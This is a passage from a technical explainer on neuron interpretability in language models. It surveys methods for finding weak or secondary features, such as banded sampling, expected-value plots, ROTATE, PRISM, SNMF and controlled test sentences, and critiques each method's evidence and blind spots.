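However the bands are chosen, reading a few snippets from each will reliably reveal only features that are common within a band. If a feature appears in a share $s$ of a band's snippets, the chance that none of $n$ random snippets contains it is $(1-s)^n$. For a feature with a 5% share, that chance is 60% with ten snippets. A 95% chance of seeing the feature requires about $3/s$ snippets, or 60 for a 5% share and 300 for a 1% share.

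### What blinded scoring found

Bricken and colleagues tried banded scoring because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on top examples. They divided each range into 11 even bands, and one of them scored examples blind, for both neurons and learned features. The maximum score was 14:

| What the annotator judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 3 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the strongly activating tokens | 5 |
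| Fit between the interpretation and the output tokens that the unit makes more likely | 3 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 3 |

A unit that lost points on output tokens could regain one if the tokens that fitted had clearly larger effects than the others. The annotator scored 412 bands from 162 neurons and features. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The median for bands of learned features was 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Learned features also scored higher in an automated version, in which the language model Claude wrote descriptions and predicted activations from across the range.

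This is strong evidence that a typical neuron in that small model has no single description that works at every activation level. It is less informative about interpretable neurons, because a neuron that scores 0 probably never had a clear label, and the medians don't show how often a neuron with clear top examples becomes confusing at lower activations. The sample was also small, at about 2.5 bands per unit.

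The learned features are a useful comparison because they also fitted their descriptions less well in the lower activation bands. For the Arabic script feature, Bricken and colleagues used a formula rather than reading snippets. It estimates how much more likely a string is if it is Arabic than in text generally. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Its share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The researchers suggest that a learned direction at a slight angle to the true one could produce weak activations that don't fit the description.

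A poor fit in the lowest band therefore doesn't establish a second feature. If the poorly fitting examples for the French neuron are a chemical formula, a recipe and a line of code, interference from many features is a reasonable explanation, but a secondary feature becomes much more likely if most are chemical formulas. The weak activations of the "left" and "right" neuron in *Softmax Linear Units* raise the same problem.

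### Weighting the histogram by activation

Band scores do not indicate how much each band matters. A plain histogram gives one answer, but weak activations are usually so common that nothing else is visible. Cammarata and colleagues, in *Curve Detectors*, proposed multiplying the height of the histogram at each activation by the activation itself. If $p(a)$ is the probability density of activation $a$, the result is a plot of $a\,p(a)$, and the area under it is the average activation:

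$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\int a\,p(a)\,da.$$

Researchers call this an expected-value plot. Colouring it by the label of the examples at each level shows how much of the average comes from each kind of input. The calculation from banded samples is simple. If band $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the summed activation, and a share $s_k$ of its snippets fit the description, then the description covers roughly

$$\sum_k w_k\,s_k$$

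of the neuron's activation. In the A and B example, the second band has a weight of two thirds and the eleventh a weight of one third, so the label "A" covers one third. The same label covers 5% of the active tokens and one of the two occupied bands. These figures are all correct, so a claim that a description "covers" a neuron needs to specify the measure.

Cammarata and colleagues devised the expected-value plot for a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that detects curves at a particular angle. The neuron fires on 11% of inputs, usually weakly. Without seeing the activations, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images, drawn from bins across the activation range, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Strong activations were too rare to see on the plain histogram, but curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the expected-value plot.

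They were looking for a second class of input that excites the neuron weakly, and concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare. The plot alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because it leaves 45% unexplained. Tracing which parts of each image had excited the neuron gives better support, because many images labeled "unrelated" turned out to contain faint curves that the annotator had missed.

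Expected-value plots can mislead in language models because activation functions such as GELU and Swish rarely output exactly zero, and tiny activations on nearly every token can add up. If the neuron in the example had an activation of 0.01 on each of the 979,000 tokens without A or B, those tokens would add 9,790 to the total, about as much as B does. A's share would drop from 33% to 20%, although nothing important had changed. The same background would make up only 0.3% of the sum of squares, so plotting both versions makes the problem easy to spot.

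Neither version measures the effect on the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, a unit's effect on the output scores is close to proportional to its activation, so larger activations matter more. Bricken and colleagues give only heuristic arguments for this in deeper models. Measuring the effect directly requires a causal test.

### Why one dataset is not enough

A neuron can look different on different kinds of text. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), which studied BERT, an older language model that turns a sentence into vectors. The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of the final-layer vector for a special token that stands for the whole sentence, not MLP neurons.

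For each of four datasets, the researchers collected the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, and annotators looked for a pattern in each set. A neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex.

Linear combinations of activations, which are other directions in the same space, produced the same illusion, so a clear theme among the top examples is weak evidence that a coordinate is special.

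Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. If similar sentences have vectors that are close together, the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another, and a different dataset will have a different group at that extreme.

The result may be weaker for MLP neurons because they have a privileged basis. In theory, BERT's final layer has none, so it is unsurprising that other directions there produced the same illusion. But in both cases, the interpretation depends on the dataset. In a collection of debates, a French neuron might look like a detector of parliamentary speech, and its response to chemical formulas can't appear in a sample without chemistry. Random directions in the same layer are also a simple control. If their top examples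 are as easy to label as the neuron's, the label is not evidence that the neuron is special.

### The French neuron and the problem of rare features

Gurnee and colleagues examined real neurons that respond to French much more thoroughly than a list of top examples allows. They first trained classifiers to recognise French passages from the average activation of a single neuron. Then they recorded the neuron's activation on every token, inside and outside French text, and found that it was active almost only in French. This also ruled out the possibility that the neuron responded only to, say, French nouns, which an average over a passage would have hidden.

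Finally, they fixed the neuron at zero and measured the loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

They think the neuron is monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove, partly because "French" has no exact boundary. The neuron also fires on French names and other strongly French tokens in text that isn't French. This looks more like a graded response, or a slightly broader primary feature, than a second feature, but that depends on how one defines "French".

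Rare features are harder to find. If the neuron also responds to something that occurs on one token in a million, random samples will almost never include it. A loss averaged over ordinary text won't reveal it either, because even if removing the neuron doubled the loss on that one token, the average would rise by only about 0.0001%. Separate averages for each token in the vocabulary can also miss it. The digit "3" appears in chemical formulas, but also in dates, prices and page numbers, so a response in formulas alone hardly changes the average for "3".

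Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend looking at top examples again, but in text that should contain little French. This works well because, in the earlier example, the highest activations all belong to B once A is out of the sample. A search through code, chemistry papers and song lyrics could reveal a different secondary feature in each. But this method can find features only where someone thinks to look, so finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

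High scores on labelled data need the same caution. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines the share of titles the neuron detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were on section titles, which the test data barely included.

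For example, suppose a neuron fires on 97% of title tokens and 1% of other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of its activations are on titles and its F1 is 0.98. In ordinary text where only 1% of tokens belong to titles, it fires on 0.97% of all tokens because they are in titles and on another 0.99% that are not, so only about half of its activations are on titles. The neuron behaves the same way in both cases, but the balanced test makes its other response look negligible. In the real case, the remaining activations were closely related to the label, but a balanced test would have hidden an unrelated feature just as well.

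### Can separate bands hold separate concepts?

So far the bands have been a way of sampling. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, go further and treat a band of activations as the unit that carries a meaning. Their method, NeuronLens, starts from texts with known classes, such as news stories about sport or business. For each neuron and class, it calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations and assigns the class the range

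$$[\mu-2.5\,\sigma,\ \mu+2.5\,\sigma].$$

If activations follow a bell curve, as these roughly did, this range includes almost 99% of the values for that class. To erase a class, the method sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls within the range.

Their neurons are coordinates of a whole layer's output hidden state near the end of the model, not MLP neurons after the nonlinearity. A hidden-state coordinate has some value on every input, so a bell curve for each class is plausible. An MLP neuron with a clear primary feature is close to zero on most inputs, so its histogram usually has a peak there and a long tail.

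Haider and colleagues compared erasing a range with setting whole neurons to zero. They applied both methods to 50% of the coordinates in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, choosing those with the largest average activations for the class. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range |
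|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Erasing an activation range removed the target class about as well as erasing whole neurons, and it generally did less damage to the other classes. The exception was GPT-2 on news topics, where confidence on the other topics fell by 22 points with ranges and 16 with whole neurons. Erasing ranges also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 for whole neurons.

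Part of the advantage follows from the design, because erasing a range changes only some of the values that erasing the whole neuron would change. The ranges are also wide. If another class has the same spread and a mean two standard deviations away, 69% of its values still fall inside the range. This may help explain why Llama lost 48 to 66 points on classes the method was supposed to spare. A stronger test would set the same number of values to zero at random and compare the damage.

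The evidence that the neurons carry several concepts is also less clear than it first appears. Haider and colleagues selected the 30% of GPT-2's coordinates with the largest average activations for each class. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, roughly twice the overlap of about 30% expected by chance. But their measure ignores sign and selects for size, so a coordinate that is large on all text, like the outliers in the residual stream, would be in both sets even if it encoded nothing about either kind of review.

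Haider and colleagues also measured how much the activations of each pair of classes overlapped within a neuron, and the results varied widely. In BERT on encyclopedia topics, 86% of pairs had an overlap below 25%, which supports the idea of separate ranges. In GPT-2 on emotions, the pairs were spread almost evenly from low overlap to high. In Llama on emotions, 76% of pairs overlapped by more than half. If a neuron carried no information about the classes, the overlap would be close to complete, so most of these neurons do carry some. But a single activation value often isn't enough to identify the class, and Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges don't fully separate the concepts.

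They also read examples from different parts of the range. For one Llama coordinate that they associate with business news, stories near the middle of the range were about business, those near the top tended towards technology, and those near the bottom tended towards world news and sport. This resembles a primary feature with others on either side. But the language model that identified the themes had been given the possible classes and each example's position in the range. Its agreement with the ranges would be much better evidence if both were hidden, as in step 4 of the procedure above.

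## Splitting one neuron's response into separate features

Reading a neuron band by band turns up snippets that don't fit the main description. Several methods now sort such snippets automatically and produce several descriptions of one neuron. Most group the text that activates the neuron. ROTATE instead decomposes the neuron's weights, so in principle it could find a feature however weak its activations are.

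### ROTATE: taking the weights apart

At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix $U$ turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. A neuron's weight vectors have the same length as the residual stream, so $U$ can be applied to them too. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) multiplies a weight vector $w$ by $U$ to get a list of token scores, $z=wU$. If $w$ encodes a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to zero.

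Kurtosis measures how far a list of numbers has this shape. Avrahamy and colleagues subtract 3 from the usual definition, so that a bell curve has a kurtosis of zero:

$$\text{Kurt}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]-3.$$

Suppose a vector gives 50 of 100,000 tokens a score of 10, and the other scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its kurtosis is about 4.3, while an equal mixture of ten such vectors, each with its own unrelated set of high-scoring tokens, has a kurtosis of only about 0.43. Raising the kurtosis therefore tends to undo the mixing. Some evidence also comes from real models, where the median neuron among those that earlier work had linked to single concepts had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

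The method works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector $h$ and reflect $w$ with the matrix $R=I-2hh^{T}/\|h\|^2$, which gives a new vector $v=wR$.
2. Adjust $h$ by gradient descent to minimise the loss below.
3. Save $v$ as a "vocabulary channel", and mask the tokens whose scores are more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean.
4. Return to the original $w$ with a new random $h$, and repeat until there are 50 channels.

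The loss rewards high kurtosis and penalises distance from the original vector:

$$L=-\lambda\log\left(1+\text{Kurt}(vU)\right)+1-\frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A reflection preserves length, and a single one can carry $w$ to any vector $v$ of the same length (using $h=w-v$), so the search can try every direction. Masking matters more, because without it 20 runs kept finding the same channel and accounted for only 19% of the weight vector's length, compared with 78% with masking. The researchers also mask "glitch tokens", barely trained vocabulary entries whose extreme scores would otherwise attract the search.

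The penalty on distance makes weak features harder to find. A neuron usually responds weakly to a feature because the feature's direction overlaps little with $w$. If the cosine between them is 0.1, moving all the way to that direction incurs a penalty of 0.9. With $\lambda=0.3$, one of the values the researchers tried, the move improves the objective only if the kurtosis there is above about 19 (assuming that $w$ itself has a kurtosis near zero). Masking the strongest tokens first makes weaker directions easier to find, but the method is still more likely to find a neuron's large components.

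The channels are at least reproducible. Four runs from different random starts on 50 Gemma neurons gave closely matching sets, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched channels. The channels also include tokens from far down the neuron's own ranking. A channel's top 50 tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in that ranking, close to what random tokens would have. Tests on real text are therefore essential, because the whole weight vector barely favours many of the tokens a channel is named after.

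### Do the channels match the neuron's behaviour?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. The search for channels needs no text, but a language model then described each channel from its top 50 tokens and the text that activated it most.

The faithfulness test checks whether a description predicts what activates the neuron. A language model writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. The channel passes if the first set produces significantly higher peak activations on average. The completeness test takes 100 of the 1,000 inputs that activate the neuron most and matches each to the channel whose direction is closest to it. A language model then tries to pick that channel's description out of five. For comparison, the researchers used the 15 directions from a residual-stream SAE that best matched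 each weight vector, with two ways of describing them. The table gives the better of the two:

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
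| Completeness, SAE | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better in every layer, and the reflection step seems to be necessary. Without it, listing a neuron's top 50 tokens, masking them and repeating gave a faithfulness of just 0.10, though this was tested on only ten neurons from each of the two Gemma layers.

 

Some of ROTATE's margin over the SAE may come from the set-up, since ROTATE had up to 50 directions per neuron to match against an input and the SAE had 15. The absolute scores are also modest. If the judge in the completeness test recognised some answers and guessed the rest, scores of 0.49 to 0.60 mean it recognised 36% to 50% of the answers. The wrong options came from other neurons, so the judge never had to tell two channels of the same neuron apart.

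To test whether a channel causes activations, the researchers scaled $v$ to length one and removed it from the gate vector:

$$w_{\text{ablated}}=w-(w\cdot v)\,v.$$

For each of a neuron's top 1,000 examples, removing the best-matching channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. This suggests that one channel usually accounts for most of the response to an input. But the best-matching channel is by definition the one closest to the input $x$, and if its direction $v$ pointed exactly along $x$, removing it would make $w\cdot x$ zero even if $v$ were meaningless. A stronger control would remove meaningless directions that are equally close to the input.

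Output vectors need a different test because a neuron adds its whole output vector whenever it fires. The researchers inserted the vector into a prompt that leads the model to describe the vector's content, then counted how often the model produced a channel's top 50 tokens. Removing that channel cut their frequency by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation. These channels show what the neuron promotes, but they aren't secondary features in the sense used here because they don't correspond to separate sets of inputs.

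One Gemma neuron shows why the sign of a gated neuron's activation matters. Its activation reaches 2.76 on code and formal text about positive and negative quantities, and −4.53 on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found gate channels for both "negative" and "until".

Avrahamy and colleagues also merged the channel descriptions into short descriptions of whole neurons and compared them with descriptions based on top examples. On text ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model chose the ROTATE version over the strongest alternative in 63% to 69% of comparisons. However, the model's instructions allowed a description to win if any one of its themes fitted, regardless of the others, so a description that lists many themes has more chances to win.

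None of these tests covers weak activations. In the earlier example, feature A gives an activation of 5 on 0.1% of tokens and feature B gives 0.5 on 2%. The researchers' sample of two million tokens would contain 2,000 examples of A, so the top 1,000 would all be examples of A. ROTATE might find B, but the completeness score would be the same whether or not it did.

Avrahamy and colleagues note that the method can't find functions unrelated to particular tokens, such as tracking position in the text. It could also miss chemical formulas, because their letters and digits appear everywhere. The researchers chose the number 50 in advance, so it is not an estimate of how many features a neuron has.

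### Describing and clustering the activating text

Other methods start from text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4o the snippets that activate a neuron most and asks for broad explanations. GPT-4o then splits these into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and each group counts as one concept. Finally, GPT-4o revises each concept's description for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round. A separate model predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the method keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

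In four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 concepts each, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting improved the correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.52 in Llama and between 0.55 and 0.66 in the other two models.

The counts are hard to interpret because the method clusters sentences about the neuron rather than its activations. For one Llama neuron that responds to the names of American college towns, the method returned three concepts: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. These look like narrower and broader versions of one feature. For another neuron, the first explanation mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions did. So the method can split one feature into several, and it can also lose a feature it had found.

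Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. A neuron with one clear, narrow meaning is probably active less often, so their average of five concepts can't be applied to interpretable neurons. The method also uses only high-activation text, so it is unlikely to find weak features in any neuron.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) cluster the text that most strongly activates a neuron. They average the neuron's activation over each 512-token excerpt and sample 1,000 excerpts from the top 1%. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. The language model Gemini then describes each group from the 20 excerpts with the highest activation. One GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had listed as possibly monosemantic received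 descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

Averaging helps weak features that occur many times in the same passage. In a 512-token excerpt, ten activations of 0.5 give the same average as a single activation of 5, about 0.01. A repeated weak feature can therefore reach the top 1%, although an isolated weak activation can't.

To score a description, Kopf and colleagues generate ten texts that fit it and compare the neuron's activations with those on 1,000 control texts. The score is the probability that a matching text has the higher activation, so 0.5 is chance. For neurons, the results were:

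| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| An existing single description | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The best of five descriptions has an advantage over a single one. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons other neurons' descriptions, the best of five still scored 0.65. The neurons' own descriptions raised that to 0.85, which is evidence that at least one usually fits. In Llama, the average score of 0.52 means that most of the others predict almost nothing, so five descriptions are not evidence of five features. PRISM returns five descriptions even for a neuron with one feature, and those five should be near-duplicates.

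Kopf and colleagues also tried text from lower in the activation range. Scores for the best description fell from 0.85 in the top quarter to 0.69 in the bottom quarter. They interpret this as a link between strong activation and good descriptions, but the scoring method is biased toward strong activation. If a description accurately captures text that barely activates a neuron, the new text generated from it should also barely activate the neuron, so it can't activate the neuron more than the control text does. A fairer test for a secondary feature would check whether the new text activates the neuron at the expected level.

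### Clustering by the cause of the activation

Two texts can be similar and activate a neuron for different reasons. A French recipe and a French match report have little in common as texts, but both would activate the French neuron because they are French. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, therefore clusters examples by the part of the input that the neuron uses. If $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP and $w$ contains the neuron's input weights, the neuron embedding is the product of the two, coordinate by coordinate:

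$$e=x\odot w.$$

The entries of $e$ add up to the neuron's value before the nonlinearity (apart from any bias), so two examples with similar embeddings reach that value in similar ways. In GPT-2 small, using $e$ gave clusters that were tighter and farther apart than using $x$ alone, with an average distance of 0.21 instead of 0.31 within clusters and 0.73 instead of 0.63 between them.

For one neuron, examples of a common behaviour outnumbered those of another by almost 50 to 1, so a reader of the top examples would easily have missed the second. The rarer behaviour still activated the neuron strongly, since Foote kept only examples with at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. This threshold excludes most secondary features as defined here, but the same clustering would work on examples with lower activations, which would be a natural way to search for weak features.

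More fundamentally, the embedding depends on the axes of the residual stream, which in theory has no privileged basis. Different axes would change the entries of $e$, and possibly the clusters. The stream's few outlier coordinates could also dominate the distances.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product to split a unit into subunits. For the inputs that activate the unit most, it clusters the contributions from the previous layer, then divides the unit's incoming weights among the clusters. A weight that matters mainly to one cluster goes to that cluster's subunit, and the subunits share the rest equally. The subunits' values always add up to the unit's original value before the nonlinearity, so the model's output doesn't change. A researcher can then alter one subunit in an experiment and leave the others alone. A random division of the weights would also add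 up exactly, so the exact sum isn't evidence that the subunits are meaningful. A feature absent from the strongest activations can't form a cluster. The main tests were on image models.

The number of examples can affect the result of any such clustering. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) ranks neurons in an image model by how clearly their top image patches separate into groups. The ranking based on 10 patches correlated at only 0.21 with the ranking based on 50, and the ranking based on 40 correlated at only 0.42.

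*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes CircuitLens, a method that takes examples from the whole activation range and groups those that share contributing attention heads and earlier features. It was built for transcoder features, whose weak activations its designers expect to be cleaner than those of neurons. It also drops contributors that appear in too few of the sampled inputs, which could remove the evidence for a rare second feature.

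### From one neuron to groups of neurons

All these methods treat a neuron in isolation, but a feature that moves one neuron slightly may move others a lot. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for such groups directly. They record the activations of all neurons in a layer on $n$ tokens as a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

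$$A\approx ZY, \qquad Y\geq 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, written as a pattern of neurons. Each column of $Y$ gives the strengths of the features on one token. As before, activations are a sum of feature directions, but now the strengths can't be negative. This is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) because the entries of $Z$ can be positive or negative.

A row of $Z$ would then list the features that affect one neuron, with the primary feature as the largest entry and secondary features as smaller ones. In practice, the method removes many of the small entries, because it keeps features sparse by retaining only the largest few percent of each column and setting the rest to zero. If chemical formulas affect hundreds of neurons strongly and the French neuron slightly, the French neuron's entry for formulas will probably be set to zero. The fit also minimises squared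 error, which gives weak activations little weight.

The groups performed well in tests. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than 75% of the features matched text fitting their descriptions more closely than they matched neutral text. Shafran and colleagues also amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and a language model rated how clearly the concept appeared and how fluent the text was. SNMF features scored higher than SAE features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples of the concept.

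Features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day's feature also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. A core neuron could reasonably be labelled "days of the week", even though it contributes to seven narrower features. Whether it has one feature or seven depends on how "feature" is defined, but the factorisation shows which other neurons distinguish the days.

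Shafran and colleagues tested the method with at most 400 features, far fewer than the number of neurons in a Llama layer. With so few, it can't recover the large set of features that superposition would allow. The result can also depend on the random starting values.

### Choosing a method

In their tests, NeuronScope, neuron embeddings and DUNE use only strong activations. PRISM uses only excerpts with a high average activation. Haider and colleagues use activation bands to cover the full range, but their method needs texts with known classes, so it can't reveal an unexpected feature.

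Computing time also limits what is practical. At nine minutes per neuron, PRISM would need about 2,150 GPU-hours for one Llama layer of 14,336 neurons, compared with a reported 6.7 for ROTATE. The ROTATE figure may be too low, because its researchers also report 11 minutes per channel for 5,000 neurons, which implies about 26 hours.

| Method | Inputs needed | Cost | What counts as success | Blind spots |
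|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | Weights; text for the descriptions | 6.7 GPU-hours per Llama layer, as reported | Descriptions predict activations; removing a channel removes the matching response | Features without characteristic tokens; weak features untested |
| NeuronScope | High-activation text and several language models | Up to 40 scored candidates per concept | Predicted activations correlate with real ones | Weak features; one feature can count as several |
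| PRISM | Excerpts with high average activation | About 9 minutes per neuron | New text that fits a description activates the neuron | Isolated weak activations; always returns five descriptions |
| Neuron embeddings | Strong examples, input vectors and weights | A few GPU-hours to collect examples for all of GPT-2 small | Tight, well-separated clusters | Activations below 75% of the maximum; depends on the stream's axes |
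| DUNE | Strong examples, previous-layer activations and weights | No additional training | Coherent subunits that add up to the original | Features absent from the strongest activations |
| SNMF | Activations of a whole layer | One factorisation per layer | Features match their descriptions and steer the output | Small contributions to a neuron; tested with at most 400 features |

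## Testing whether a suspected second feature is real

Suppose one of these methods suggests that the French neuron also responds to chemical formulas. The neuron may instead respond to something that appears alongside formulas, or only to a few strings that formulas contain. Even a real response to formulas may have no effect on the model's predictions.

### Crossing the two features

Suppose a neuron responds to feature A with an activation of 5, and its average activation on tokens with feature B is 0.5. The neuron may give 0.5 on every B token. Or it may ignore B completely, while 10% of B tokens also have A:

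$$0.1\times 5+0.9\times 0=0.5.$$

A histogram of the activations on B tokens helps, because the values cluster around 0.5 in one case and split between 0 and 5 in the other. It is less helpful if A is graded, or if B comes with some third feature that nobody has recognised. It is safer to write new text in which A and B vary independently:

| Text | Example for the French neuron | If it responds to B | If it ignores B |
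|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | An English sentence | 0 | 0 |
| A only | The same sentence in French | 5 | 5 |
| B only | The English sentence with a formula | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | The French sentence with a formula | More than 5 | 5 |

The text that contains only B distinguishes between the two explanations. About 25 such sentences would be enough if the activations have a standard deviation of 0.5, because the standard error of the average would then be 0.1.

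The text with both features can reveal an effect that B has only when A is present. For example, a neuron might compute $\text{ReLU}(5.5a+cb-0.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. With $c=1$, B alone gives an activation of 0.5. With $c=0.4$, B alone gives zero, but adding B to text with A raises the activation from 5 to 5.4. In a gated neuron, where two factors multiply, B can also scale the response to A without activating the neuron by itself.

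A neuron that seems to respond to chemical formulas may instead respond to the capital letters, digits or scientific topic that come with them. Part numbers such as "XK-4471" test for the letters and digits, and sentences about chemistry without formulas test for the topic. If part numbers activate the neuron as much as formulas do, "chemical formulas" is the wrong description.

Language models can write this kind of text. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to find the learned feature that best matched each of 20 concepts in Gemma 2 9B. To test for Portuguese, the agents wrote Portuguese sentences, translated them into Spanish or English, and added English text about Portugal or its language. One feature activated at 26.33 on Portuguese, 1.80 on the Spanish translation and zero on both kinds of English text, so it responded to the language, not the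 topic or the sentence's meaning.

The agents were less reliable at interpreting the results. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that was more active on an English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, dismissed an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. Such mistakes are less likely if you decide before running the test what result would count against the hypothesis.

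### Ruling out a shared word form

In a search for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. The candidate also activated on phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats, with 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". The model concluded that the candidate detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

The French neuron could cause a similar confusion because some chemical symbols are also French words. "Au" is gold and "to the", "La" is lanthanum and "the", and "Ne" is neon and the first half of the negation "ne ... pas". If the tokenizer splits AuCl₃ after "Au", the model receives a token that also occurs in French text. A neuron that responds to AuCl₃ and LaF₃ but not to H₂SO₄ may just be responding to French words.

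Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied this effect with ordinary ambiguous words. They took 407 English nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They then compared the MLP activations at the target words in four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both financial | Financial "bank" and river "bank" |
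| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models they tested, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. To compare layers, they divided this gap by the difference between the most and least similar conditions:

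$$R=\frac{M_{\text{same word, different sense}}-M_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{M_{\text{same word, same sense}}-M_{\text{different word, different sense}}}.$$

In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It was already 0.71 in the token embeddings, the model's input vectors, so most of the effect in the first layer probably comes from the input.

Ait Hou and Hwa also applied standard polysemanticity scores to their data. Among pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word form. This figure applies only to ambiguous words, and they say it is not a general rate. Correcting the scores for word form removed the flag from only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction considered only 50 neurons per word. Still, these results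 provide no evidence that word forms explain most polysemantic neurons.

A simple test for a single neuron is to replace the word it activates on. If a finance neuron activates weakly on "bank" in a sentence about a river, you can replace "bank" with "shore" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. If the activation drops to zero, the neuron was responding to the word "bank". The word itself could still count as a secondary feature, but "rivers" would be the wrong name for it.

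### Checking a description for both kinds of error

A neuron's description can be wrong because the neuron doesn't fire on text that fits the description, or because it fires on text that doesn't fit. A missed secondary feature causes the second kind of error.

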